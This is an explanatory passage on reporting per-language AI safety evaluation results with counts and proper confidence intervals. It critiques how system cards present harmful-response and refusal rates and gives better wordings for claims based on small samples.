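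Withholding counts also prevents later studies from combining them. Suppose two evaluators test the same model in Swahili with the same judge but different prompts, and each finds 8 harmful answers out of 75. Under the health agency's rule, neither would publish its rate. Their combined count is 16 out of 150, which reduces the interval's width to 99% of the rate, well within the limit (own calculation).

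The rule can even hide a serious failure. If a model gave harmful answers to 20 of 25 requests in one language, the Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 59% to 93%. The rate would not meet the rule's requirements for sample size or interval width, although the model would clearly be unsafe in that language.

Evaluators should therefore always publish the counts but be more selective about percentages, for which the minimum of 30 is a convenient cut-off. The table above, for example, gives "6/25" for the Yoruba contextual requests without converting it to 24%. A press release or social media post has no room for denominators and intervals, so the evaluator can give the pooled result alone and link to the table.

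Dahir chose another compromise for the seven harm categories in the Somali benchmark, which have 10 to 20 prompts each. A heatmap shows the gap in refusals for each model and category by colour, with no numbers in the cells, because Dahir considered the estimates good enough only to indicate a direction. This avoids false precision, but readers can still rank the categories by shade and cannot see the counts or the uncertainty. The text also reports averages over the four models to two decimals, from 0.53 for misinformation to 0.80 for privacy. The privacy category has only ten prompts, and eight refusals out of ten would have a Wilson interval from 49% to 94% (own calculation). Printing counts such as "8/10" in the cells would have been more cautious and more useful than colours. Dahir plans to add intervals for each category in a larger version.

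### What system cards print

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The main table combines results from all seven languages. Without a system prompt, Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 96.34% (± 0.16%) of the requests, compared with 97.46% (± 0.13%) for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

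If each language had the same number of requests, an overall harmful-response rate of 3.66% could mean 3.66% in every language, or 1% in six languages and nearly 20% in the seventh (own calculation).

Anthropic could have added a row per language with little risk that readers would mistake noise for a difference, so lack of precision does not explain the missing rates. The table's caption does not define the ± figure, which implies about 14,000 independent responses if it is a standard error and about 53,000 if it is half the width of a 95% interval. Either way, with equal shares per language, each language's rate would have a ± of only about 0.4 points (own calculation).

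The card also shows the problems with symmetric intervals near 0% and 100%. In the child safety results, rates of 100% and 0.00% have no ± figure. Claude Fable 5's refusal rate for harmless requests on the Claude.ai website is 0.12% (± 0.15%), an interval that extends below zero. On multi-turn conversations, Claude Opus 5 scored 99% (± 2%), which extends above 100%. Printing the counts with Wilson intervals would fix all three problems and show whether "100%" meant 100 responses or 10,000.

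Anthropic puts the best score in each column in bold and underlines the second best. For multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, the best score without a system prompt is 69% (± 9%), ahead of 63% (± 10%). Anthropic's formatting therefore gives a ranking to models whose results are too close to separate. Anthropic is more careful in the accompanying text, describing Claude Opus 5 as broadly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8.

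In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned against comparing results across the ten risk areas in its multi-turn tests, because each test case had its own grading rubric. A multilingual table could carry a similar warning against ranking languages. The same card reports no statistically significant differences between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 in any risk area. With 98 test cases, or about ten per area, only very large differences could have been significant, even though Anthropic ran each case ten times.

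Outside the laboratories, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) presents its multilingual results as a leaderboard. This is easy to read, but readers cannot tell from the order whether neighbouring models really differ.

There is no settled standard for presenting per-language results. In its January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge. The announcement introduced draft guidance, open for comment until the end of March, which includes a section on analysing and reporting results.

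### Rewriting claims that go too far

A comparison can be arithmetically correct and still be overstated. For example, "Yoruba is six times as unsafe on contextual prompts as Tagalog is on standard ones" correctly divides 24% by 4%, but it rests on 6 harmful answers against 2. The approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 28 (own calculation). The comparison also changes both the language and the type of request, so readers cannot tell which of them matters. And it calls a language unsafe, although the evaluation tested a model. Two sentences would be defensible: "On contextual requests, the model gave answers labelled harmful to 6 of 25 in Yoruba and 3 of 25 in Tagalog, too few to show a difference. Across the five languages, it did so for 24 of 125 contextual requests and 11 of 250 standard ones."

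A count of zero is better reported as "The judge found no harmful answers to 75 English requests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%" than as "The model is completely safe in English", which presents the zero as a guarantee. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar caveat for its alignment tests, added six days after publication: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". An evaluator can put a sentence like this beside any zero, but should still give the number of prompts.

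Relative differences between small counts can sound dramatic. "The model is 60% more dangerous in Swahili than in Tagalog" describes a difference between 8 harmful answers and 5, but omits the counts and the uncertainty. The evaluator could instead write: "The model gave answers labelled harmful to 8 of 75 requests in Swahili and 5 of 75 in Tagalog. The difference is 4 percentage points, with an interval from −6 to 14, so either language could have the higher true rate."

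A headline that names a "worst language" has the same problem. A headline based on the pooled result can be just as short, such as "Small Llama model gave more harmful answers in five languages than in English".
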